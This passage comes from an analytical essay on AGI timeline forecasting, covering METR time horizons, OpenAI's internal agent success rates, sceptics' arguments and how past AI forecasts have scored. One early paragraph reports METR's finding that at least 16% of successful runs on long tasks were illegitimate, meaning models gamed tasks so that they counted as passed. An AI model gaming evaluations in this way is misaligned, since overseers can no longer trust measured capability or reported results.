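It can also make progress look faster, because reinforcement learning needs the same kind of task. Companies can train a model on a problem millions of times only if a computer can check the answers, so models improve most at the kind of work that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check. Mother Jones notes that the faster pace METR found at Anthropic was also on well-specified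 tests.

Suppose AI has a one-hour horizon on all work, and that the horizon doubles every four months on checkable tasks and every twelve months on everything else. After two years, the horizon is 64 hours on checkable tasks and four hours on the rest. A benchmark made up of checkable tasks would measure progress on those tasks correctly, but applying its doubling time to a whole job would produce a larger error each year.

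According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR judged in its May 2026 risk report that at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. If METR left such runs in its data, a measured success rate of 50% would really be 42%. On Claude Mythos Preview's curve, the true horizon would then be about two-thirds of the measured one. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach any given length only two months later than measured.

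### An uneven ruler

Time horizons may also be a poor scale for the tasks they do cover. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

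The leading models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so a trend line through those years overstates how quickly they were improving. The easy stretch doesn't explain the growth since then, which was all above 30 minutes. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the longest horizon rose from one hour to about twelve.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, the way each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. A benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but Lewis doubts that it can show how much better. If he is right, nobody can say that AI capability itself is growing exponentially. The objection doesn't affect forecasts of when AI will complete month-long software tasks, because they need only a measure that rises predictably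 as far as one month. It does apply when a forecaster goes on to say how far those tasks are from AGI.

### What AI completes inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described a study of tasks that the company's own researchers gave to coding agents. An AI agent reviewed the sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours.

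A November update with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives the share of tasks that agents completed without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied greatly by type of work. Agents completed 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but only 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Task length may explain part of this spread, since checking on a training run is probably quicker than writing a serving system.

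In November the technology writer Ramez Naam compared data of this kind with the benchmark trend in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He found that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He then inferred METR's 80% horizon from the ECI, on which a rise of about five points has corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. The inferred horizon was about six hours for the Google comparison, 41 times as long as the figure he found there, and about nine hours for the OpenAI comparison, 33 times as long.

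Nine hours is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview in April, and doubling that every four months gives just under nine hours by October. The company figures have weaknesses too. OpenAI had an AI estimate how long tasks take, while METR timed people on many of its tasks. OpenAI also counts only tasks whose outcome the reviewing agent could establish, so even this sample probably leans towards work that is easy to check. Google published its figures with Gemini 4 Argon, its newest leading model. Naam describes them as a chart very similar to OpenAI's but for a single period, so they can't show a trend.

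Naam's 16 minutes is higher than the figure OpenAI's data give directly because he adjusted for failures that were not the model's fault, such as when a researcher had set an ambiguous or impossible task or one of the AI's software tools had broken. The adjustment makes the comparison with METR fairer, since benchmark designers try to remove faulty tasks. But it is reliable only if someone can tell an impossible task from one the AI merely failed, and it discounts failures to work out what a vague request means, even though doing so is part of most jobs. Naam reports that the adjustment hardly affects his conclusions.

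### METR's tests of judgement

METR has started to include less tidy tasks in its own tests. For the November report by Kinniment and colleagues, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results. They considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing good evaluations is part of an AI researcher's job, so this result is a direct reason to doubt that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is close. It is weaker evidence about how long one will take to arrive, because two tasks tried at one date can't show whether a model that designs no useful evaluations is one version or ten away from designing some.

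### Does the gap only delay AGI?

One reply to Naam from people who trust the benchmark trends is that much of his gap may come from the two scales measuring different people's time. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers on the same repairs. If OpenAI's reviewing agent estimated how long an experienced researcher would take, a similar correction would shrink the gap from between 33 and 41 times to between about two and eight times. However, OpenAI describes the estimate only as the time "a human" would take.

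Researchers may also set harder tasks as models improve. OpenAI found that its staff delegated longer and more high-level work during 2026. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but one four-hour task can be much harder than another, and success rates will understate progress if researchers keep delegating the harder ones. Success rates could also overstate progress. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. Researchers might, for example, have learned which tasks the agents do well.

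AI can be useful even if its 80% horizon is short. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The definition of an Automated Coder (AC) uses a similar trade-off, in which a company would rather lose all of its software engineers than lose the AC. By that standard, OpenAI's agents are already valuable but well short of AC, and this comparison doesn't depend on task lengths.

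The most important reply is that a constant gap only postpones the date. A 40-fold gap takes log₂(40) ≈ 5.3 doublings to close, which is 21 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 37 months if every seven. The next table adds this delay to the earlier projections for 80% success.

| Target | Doubling time | On METR's tasks | With a constant 40-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 4 months | March 2028 | December 2029 |
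| One year of work | 4 months | May 2029 | Early 2031 |
| One month of work | 7 months | August 2029 | Autumn 2032 |
| One year of work | 7 months | September 2031 | Late 2034 |

Even if Naam is right about the size of the gap, AI could still do a month of real work before 2030 at the faster rate. At that rate, the date when AI could do a year of work moves from 2029 to 2031, just outside the 2028 to 2030 range. At the slower rate, that date was already outside the range, and the gap delays it by another three years. The delay matters a good deal to someone who expects AGI in 2029 but very little to someone choosing between 2030 and 2060.

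### When the gap widens

A widening gap is more serious, because the benchmark then gives the wrong doubling time for real work. Suppose the 80% horizon for real work inside OpenAI starts at 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubles every eight months, while METR's doubles every four. Each hour added to METR's horizon would then correspond to a smaller gain in the real-work horizon than the hour before. The real-work horizon would need 12.9 doublings to reach a work-year, which would take until the middle of 2035.

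Naam argues that this is happening. He finds that the length of task AI could complete inside OpenAI at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. We can check this roughly with OpenAI's published rates. Assuming the typical task in each group is in the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours), we can draw METR's curve through the two rates for March and the two for October.

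| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time | One year of work at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | Late 2030 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | Around 2047 |

Measured at a 50% success rate, AI has been improving on OpenAI's real tasks almost as quickly as on METR's. At 80%, it has hardly improved, which agrees with Naam. Both results may have arisen because agents have become much better at long tasks but no more reliable on short ones, perhaps because the remaining failures on short tasks come from vague requests or unfamiliar internal systems.

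The second row, however, is sensitive to small changes in the data, because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to 15 minutes. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 14% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for March would be nine minutes, and its doubling time would fall from 19 months to eight. Naam's estimate is probably more stable because he worked from OpenAI's full charts, but he also relies on a few months of data from one company, whose staff were changing what they delegated during that time. The growth at 50% is better supported. On present evidence, the gap is large and may be widening at high reliability, but nobody can yet say how fast.

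### Abilities that may be missing

Forecasts that extrapolate benchmark trends assume that AI already has every ability AGI requires and only needs more of each. If AI lacks one of these abilities, there is no trend to extrapolate for it, and the date of AGI depends on when someone finds a way to add it.

Learning on the job is the most common candidate. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. One of his reasons was that with AI agents, "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it". A new employee who makes a mistake in her first week can avoid it for the rest of her career, but a language model stops learning in this sense when its training ends. An agent can write notes for itself, but it must read them again each time, and notes are a poor way to pass on a skill. Karpathy made his estimate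 before the rapid progress in coding of early 2026. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically begun to work in December, so a decade may no longer be his estimate.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has not softened his criticism of large language models. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system trained mainly on text doesn't acquire the understanding of the physical world that people use to plan. He founded a company to develop an alternative, so he has a commercial interest in being right, as do the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

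The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models fail unpredictably when a problem differs from those in their training data. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in September that he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Many people who expect AGI in 2028 would agree with him about Astra, so his position on Astra is weak evidence of how far away he thinks AGI is.

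In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on what the tests measure. They argue that passing a bar exam is weak evidence that an AI can practise law, because lawyers spend their days on work that no exam tests. Kapoor still holds this view. Newsroom America reports that in November he welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and said he wasn't surprised that models did badly on them. But much of the pair's case is about how slowly organisations adopt new technology, which is irrelevant to definitions of AGI based on capability.

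OpenAI's researchers provide some evidence about AI's judgement. They told the company that agents lack "research taste", and Infobae reports that they attributed all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra's pretraining to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety still attributed every idea they named to people. So AI's contribution to research ideas was small in the autumn of 2026, but no longer zero in every area. This gradual change doesn't fit well with the claim that AI is missing something altogether.

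Very long tasks should help settle the question about learning. Someone who works on a project for a year uses what she discovered in the early months to do the later work. An AI that reliably completed such projects would need to do the same, whether by changing its connections or by keeping very good notes. But a benchmark of year-long tasks could still fail to test this if the tasks came with complete documentation and left little to discover.

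### Sceptical evidence that has expired

Sceptics have also relied on benchmarks, and some of their best examples are out of date. In April 2025 a writer on an online forum predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. His leading evidence was ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids. The solver works out the rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid, which most people find manageable. Every OpenAI model he listed from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 had scored 0.0%, and the best score at the time was below 5%. He wrote that a chart of the results would be mostly a flat line.

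Commenters replied that the designers had chosen puzzles that existing models failed, so low scores soon after the launch were no surprise. One suggested that scores might jump within one or two model generations. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, then introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. When the test was released in March, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. In September the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

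The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and the forum writer had said in advance that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 wouldn't make a system AGI. He is right, but if scores near zero were a reason to think AGI was far away, high scores must be a reason to think it is nearer, because expected evidence has to balance. How much nearer he should think it is depends on how much weight he gave the low scores.

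His other arguments are harder to check. For example, he wrote that AGI seems to need deep scientific breakthroughs that could easily take decades. That may be true, but he named no result that would count against it. Sceptics who think AI can't learn on the job could make a more testable claim by predicting how much better an agent will do on its hundredth day with a company's software than on its first.

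## How accurate have recent AI forecasts been?

Nobody can score an AGI forecast yet, but since 2021 forecasters have made many dated predictions about smaller advances, and some of those dates have passed. Forecasts of AI test scores have been too low more often than too high. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on jobs and economic growth so far, but they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. The heads of those companies have usually predicted advances too early.

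### Test scores

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark results from 2021 to 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

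In a larger exercise in 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. The next table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

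| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A forecaster who divides probability among many possible scores must give each a small share, so a low probability for the actual score is not always a mistake. But all four errors were in the same direction, with AI scoring higher than most participants expected and reaching gold level sooner. These errors are not independent, because better language models produced all of the results.

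The same people were too optimistic about clean energy, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Both rules benefited from questions about unlikely events and slowly changing quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat the trend rule.

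Members of the LEAP panel, which began in 2025, had seen far better models than earlier forecasters had, but still expected slow progress. In its first surveys, 23% of experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, who sits on the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. His review is useful because it compares several groups, but he chose which forecasts to include and scored his own among them. He has also argued since March 2025 that there is a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

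In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set has only 15 problems, so 33% is five problems. Four earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total. That is a real advance, but a smaller one than reaching a 2030 forecast within weeks suggests. Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems on a set of this size.

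An AI model nearly reached the LEAP panel's end-of-2026 forecast for METR's 80% time horizon before the survey had closed. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. The median forecast was therefore about what someone would get by extrapolating the whole record since 2019 rather than the faster growth since 2024. Todd similarly explains his own early errors by saying that he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, while progress stayed on the new one.

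People who follow AI closely forecast more accurately over a single year. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the best AI scores on five tests at the end of the year. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts and the outcomes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The starting scores include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

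| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems, with human experts at 1 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real Python programs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

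The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the o3 announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For the five tests, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, but for AI companies' revenue only 58% did.

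### Why 2% to 4% can be a large step

Percentage scores can make early progress look small, which may explain some of the low forecasts. Todd admits he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a test follows a logistic curve, like the one METR fits to its tasks, each equal improvement in a model multiplies its odds of solving a given problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, from 0.020 to 0.042. Doubling the odds at a score of 10% raises the score to about 18%, while a rise from 10% to 12% multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

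Suppose the best score on a test is 2% and the odds of a correct answer double every two months. The next eight scores are 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72% and 84%. Someone who saw the first two-point gain and expected the same gain every two months would have forecast 18% instead of 84%.

FrontierMath scores rose from 2% in late 2024 to 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. The odds of a correct answer grew at a roughly steady rate, doubling about five times in the first period and about four and a half times in the next nine months. Extending the first rate would have given about 90% for September 2026. But o3 had already reached 24% by the start of 2025. From there, the odds doubled only about once during the year, and extending that rate would have given 55%. Using odds accounts for the 100% limit on scores, but a forecaster must still choose which past results to measure from.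 Epoch AI also corrected errors in many of the benchmark's questions in June 2026, so the latest score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

### Python code and unsolved mathematics

In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median forecast for when AI would write simple Python code was about 2027. When Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023, the median was 2025. 80,000 Hours judged that AI might have been able to do this in 2023 and definitely could by 2024, which would make the 2022 forecast three or four years too late.

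The full item is stricter than its short name suggests. AI must write "concise, efficient, human-readable" code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list, given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort sorting lists. In a 2025 online discussion, someone who had answered the survey gave ChatGPT the task and judged that it failed, because its program lacked at least two lines for handling unusual inputs. Another commenter replied that the program handled a one-item list correctly anyway, and that the task gave no reason to expect inputs that weren't lists. If the item is read strictly, the 2022 forecast might have been about right.

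AI Impacts respondents made a much larger error on mathematics, if a recent result holds up. In December 2024 they predicted that AI would solve an unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. For his own version of the question, Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Formal validation could take several years, but OpenAI has since reported solving hundreds of other open problems.

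If the median forecast for an AI milestone is 2054, reaching it early shows at once that the forecast was too late, but nobody can show that the forecast was too early until 2054 has passed. The date forecasts settled so far therefore include too many that underestimated progress. Questions about a fixed date, such as a test score at the end of 2025, don't have this bias.

### Revenue, jobs and public opinion

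Forecasts about AI's effects outside testing have a more mixed record.

| Question | Who forecast, and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | AI Digest participants, around January 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters, before July 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
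| Work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters in Todd's review, 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Todd in March 2025, and most others | None | None |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest participants, around January 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |

The AI Digest participants' revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Their median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the old figure explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew faster than they predicted, by a factor of 4.8 in one year. Todd, by contrast, forecast $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026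 and thinks he may have been too optimistic.

The correct forecasts of no large change in GDP and employment are less impressive than they seem, because neither changes much in most years. Forecasters who expected public alarm did worse, including some AI Digest participants who thought lost jobs and safety fears would push concern above 5%.

Survey participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three levels. Epoch AI attributes the low weapons forecast mainly to participants who underestimated how much AI could help non-experts with biology.

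### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* contains enough numerical predictions for its writers to grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measures the pace of AI progress relative to the scenario. If AI takes 16 months to reach a level that the scenario has it reaching in 12, the pace is 75%. The February 2026 estimate of the overall pace was about 65%, and a note added in July raised it to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives a range of 70 to 90%.

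The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. By September 2026 Anthropic's was around $65 billion, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in the scenario. The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace in the faulty graph the group had published.

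The overall pace also depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the forecasters removed older predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power from the August grading, so some of the rise since February may come from the choice of predictions.

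Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research have been the least stable part of the grading. They scored 17% in February, mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the time the scenario began, according to a comment by one of the graders on Second Thoughts. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's contribution to the pace of progress, a closely related quantity, was five months ahead of the scenario. The assessment had moved from far behind to ahead in nine months, and much of the change came from new estimates of the quantity being graded.

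Some of the scenario's political and social predictions were wrong. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but it has not visibly done so. The forecasters say their biggest error was about public attention to AI, although one of them doubts that this should count in a grade for the speed of AI progress.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's review, found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and described progress as about a month behind. The scenario appeared in April, so five months of predicted progress took about six, a pace of about 83%. Kokotajlo had also written an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years, though the writer of that post also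 worked on *AI 2027* and so is not a neutral judge.

In August Kokotajlo used the grading to help forecast when the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This assumes that the scenario's later stages will be delayed in the same proportion as its early ones. But the early stages mostly continued existing trends, while the later ones depend on AI speeding up its own development, and the predictions for 2025 provide very little evidence about that.

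### The record of company leaders

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. By September, it had settled five, and four of those had failed. Three of the failures came from heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists. The one success was researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet on AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The sample is very small, and the site favors predictions that attract attention and uses two AI models to check its verdicts.

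A forecast can miss its date and still be close. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Anthropic later reported a lower share, over 80% of merged code in May. Amodei's 90% forecast therefore looks somewhat early for his own company, though it was further off for programming as a whole. Musk's claim was not close on any ordinary reading.

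Todd thinks company leaders are only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that events they expect in six months tend to happen in six to 18 months. Over longer periods, this range becomes too wide to be of much use. In January 2026, for example, Amodei said that AI was six to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish. Under Todd's rule, that could mean any date from July 2026 to January 2029.

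Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" for early 2027 is a more important test. Redwood Research interprets the term as AI that can do virtually all AI research without human help. In October, OpenAI's agents still couldn't complete most of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided, so reaching that level on time would require very rapid progress in a few months.

### Does the error carry over to AGI dates?

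A forecaster who underestimated AI's test scores has a reason to move her AGI date earlier, but how far depends on why she chose that date. Suppose Dana expected AI to master the leading tests in 2030 and reach AGI two years later, while Emil expected the same test results but thought AGI would take another 15 years. If AI masters the tests in 2026 and neither changes their estimate of the wait, Dana's date moves from 2032 to 2028 and Emil's from 2045 to 2041, so they are still 13 years apart.

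Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Ege Erdil differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the test results about equally well. Those who expected it later scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that accurate benchmark forecasts from a group with a median HLMI date of 2030 would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. That inference is weak because people with later dates scored equally well, so their accuracy would support a later arrival just as much. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with how likely participants thought various disasters were by 2100.

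LEAP's experts have the best reason to revise their AGI date, because they also forecast slow AI progress in the same questionnaire. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030. If METR's 80% horizon has kept doubling every four months since April 2026, it passed eight hours around the end of September. An error of about four years would, by itself, move their conditional AGI median from 2050 to about 2046. A larger revision would require evidence that the remaining work will also go faster than they expect.

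Forecasters who already expected fast progress, or have since corrected themselves, have less reason to change their forecasts. Todd, for example, says his forecasts became more accurate after he started using the faster trend and treating early gains as large steps.

Revenue is better evidence than test scores that forecasters underestimate useful AI. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. As Epoch AI notes, revenue has grown faster than either group expected, and customers pay for work rather than test results. Still, revenue of $100 billion a year is only about a thousandth of the world's output, so AI companies could keep beating revenue forecasts for several years while people still did nearly all paid work.

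## Why is it hard to judge AGI forecasts within ten years?

Anyone can check a forecast of test scores or revenue within a year or two, but the only direct test of an AGI forecast is whether a single event happens. Suppose that at the start of 2027 Fay gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, and Gil gives it 12%. If AGI arrives by then, Fay gave that outcome about 4.2 times as much probability as Gil did (50/12). If it doesn't, she gave that outcome about 0.57 times as much probability as he did (50/88).

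By Bayes' rule, an observer should multiply the odds in favour of Fay's view by whichever ratio applies. Someone who starts out trusting Fay and Gil equally would give Fay's view a probability of 81% if AGI arrives and 36% if three years pass without it. AGI in 2029 would count heavily against Gil's view, while its absence would count only slightly against Fay's, because Fay thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive.

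The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy, the Brier score, leads to the same conclusion. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Gil scores 0.01 if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029 and 0.77 if it has. Fay scores 0.25 either way, and so does anyone whose median date is the end of 2029. So whether AGI has arrived by a person's median date helps us judge that forecast only when we compare it with a different one.

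Forecasters who nearly agree are even harder to tell apart. Suppose two people each assume a constant yearly hazard, one with a median at the end of 2029 and the other at the end of 2032. AGI by the end of 2029 would be only 1.7 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second.

### From 2027 to 2036

More years without AGI provide more evidence, but the amount depends on what Fay expects after 2029. In the next table, Gil's hazard is always 4.2% a year and Fay's is 21% until the end of 2029. Each figure is the number by which an observer should multiply the odds in Fay's favour if AGI still hasn't arrived.

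| No AGI by the end of | Fay's hazard stays at 21% | It falls to 10% after 2029 | It falls to 2% after 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2028 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2029 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2030 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 2032 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 2034 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 2036 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

If Fay's hazard stays the same, the evidence favours Gil by 6.6 to one at the end of 2036. It would not reach ten to one, a common threshold for strong evidence, until early 2039. If her hazard falls to 10%, the evidence in 2036 is still weaker than three to one.

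In the last column, the evidence shifts back towards Fay's forecast after 2029. From then on, she thinks AGI is less likely than Gil does in any given year, so each further year without it surprises him more. People who expect AGI either by about 2030 or much later hold a view like Fay's, and its continued absence after 2030 hardly counts against them. They may well be right that it could take much longer, but they need to publish that possibility in advance, because anyone can add it to a forecast that has already failed.

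### Seven windows and shared mistakes

Past ten-year forecasts can't make up for the lack of outcomes, because only seven non-overlapping ten-year windows fit between 1956, when AI research began as a field, and 2026. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in each window, there would be a 48% chance of it arriving in none of them. If it had a 5% chance in each, that figure would be 70%, so the record barely distinguishes a forecaster who said 10% from one who said 5%.

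Starting a new window every year gives 61 windows instead of seven, but neighbouring windows share nine of their ten years. Someone who treated all 61 as independent would calculate that such a record had only a 0.16% chance of occurring if the 10% forecasts were right, and would wrongly reject a reasonable forecast.

Adding more forecasters doesn't help much either, since those who forecast at the same time rely on the same evidence. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI companies also share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors similar. If the errors of 15 forecasters have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average is about as accurate as that of two independent forecasters. The same is true of 1,900 forecasters, roughly the number on the Metaculus question. If 2029 ends without AGI, a hundred forecasts centred on that year will all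 look too early, and they may all have missed for the same reason.

### Which version of a forecast should count?

Forecasters usually revise their median forecasts before the predicted dates arrive. In 2023 Chris_Leong reported that Metaculus put weakly general AI a little over two years away, or around 2025. By July 2025 the median had moved to May 2027. The 2023 forecast was apparently too early, but Metaculus forecasters had already replaced it by the time it came due. Kokotajlo's AGI median has been 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030 at different times since the start of 2024, so AGI arriving in any of those years would match one of his forecasts.

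Scoring only the first version of a forecast ignores what the forecaster learned later, while scoring only the last rewards last-minute corrections. It is fairer to fix the question at the start and score each forecast for as long as it stands. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that won a US government forecasting tournament, did something similar. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, its members could update their forecasts until a question closed, and its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts across 200 questions.

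As an example, Hana and Ivan forecast at the start of each year whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2029. It doesn't.

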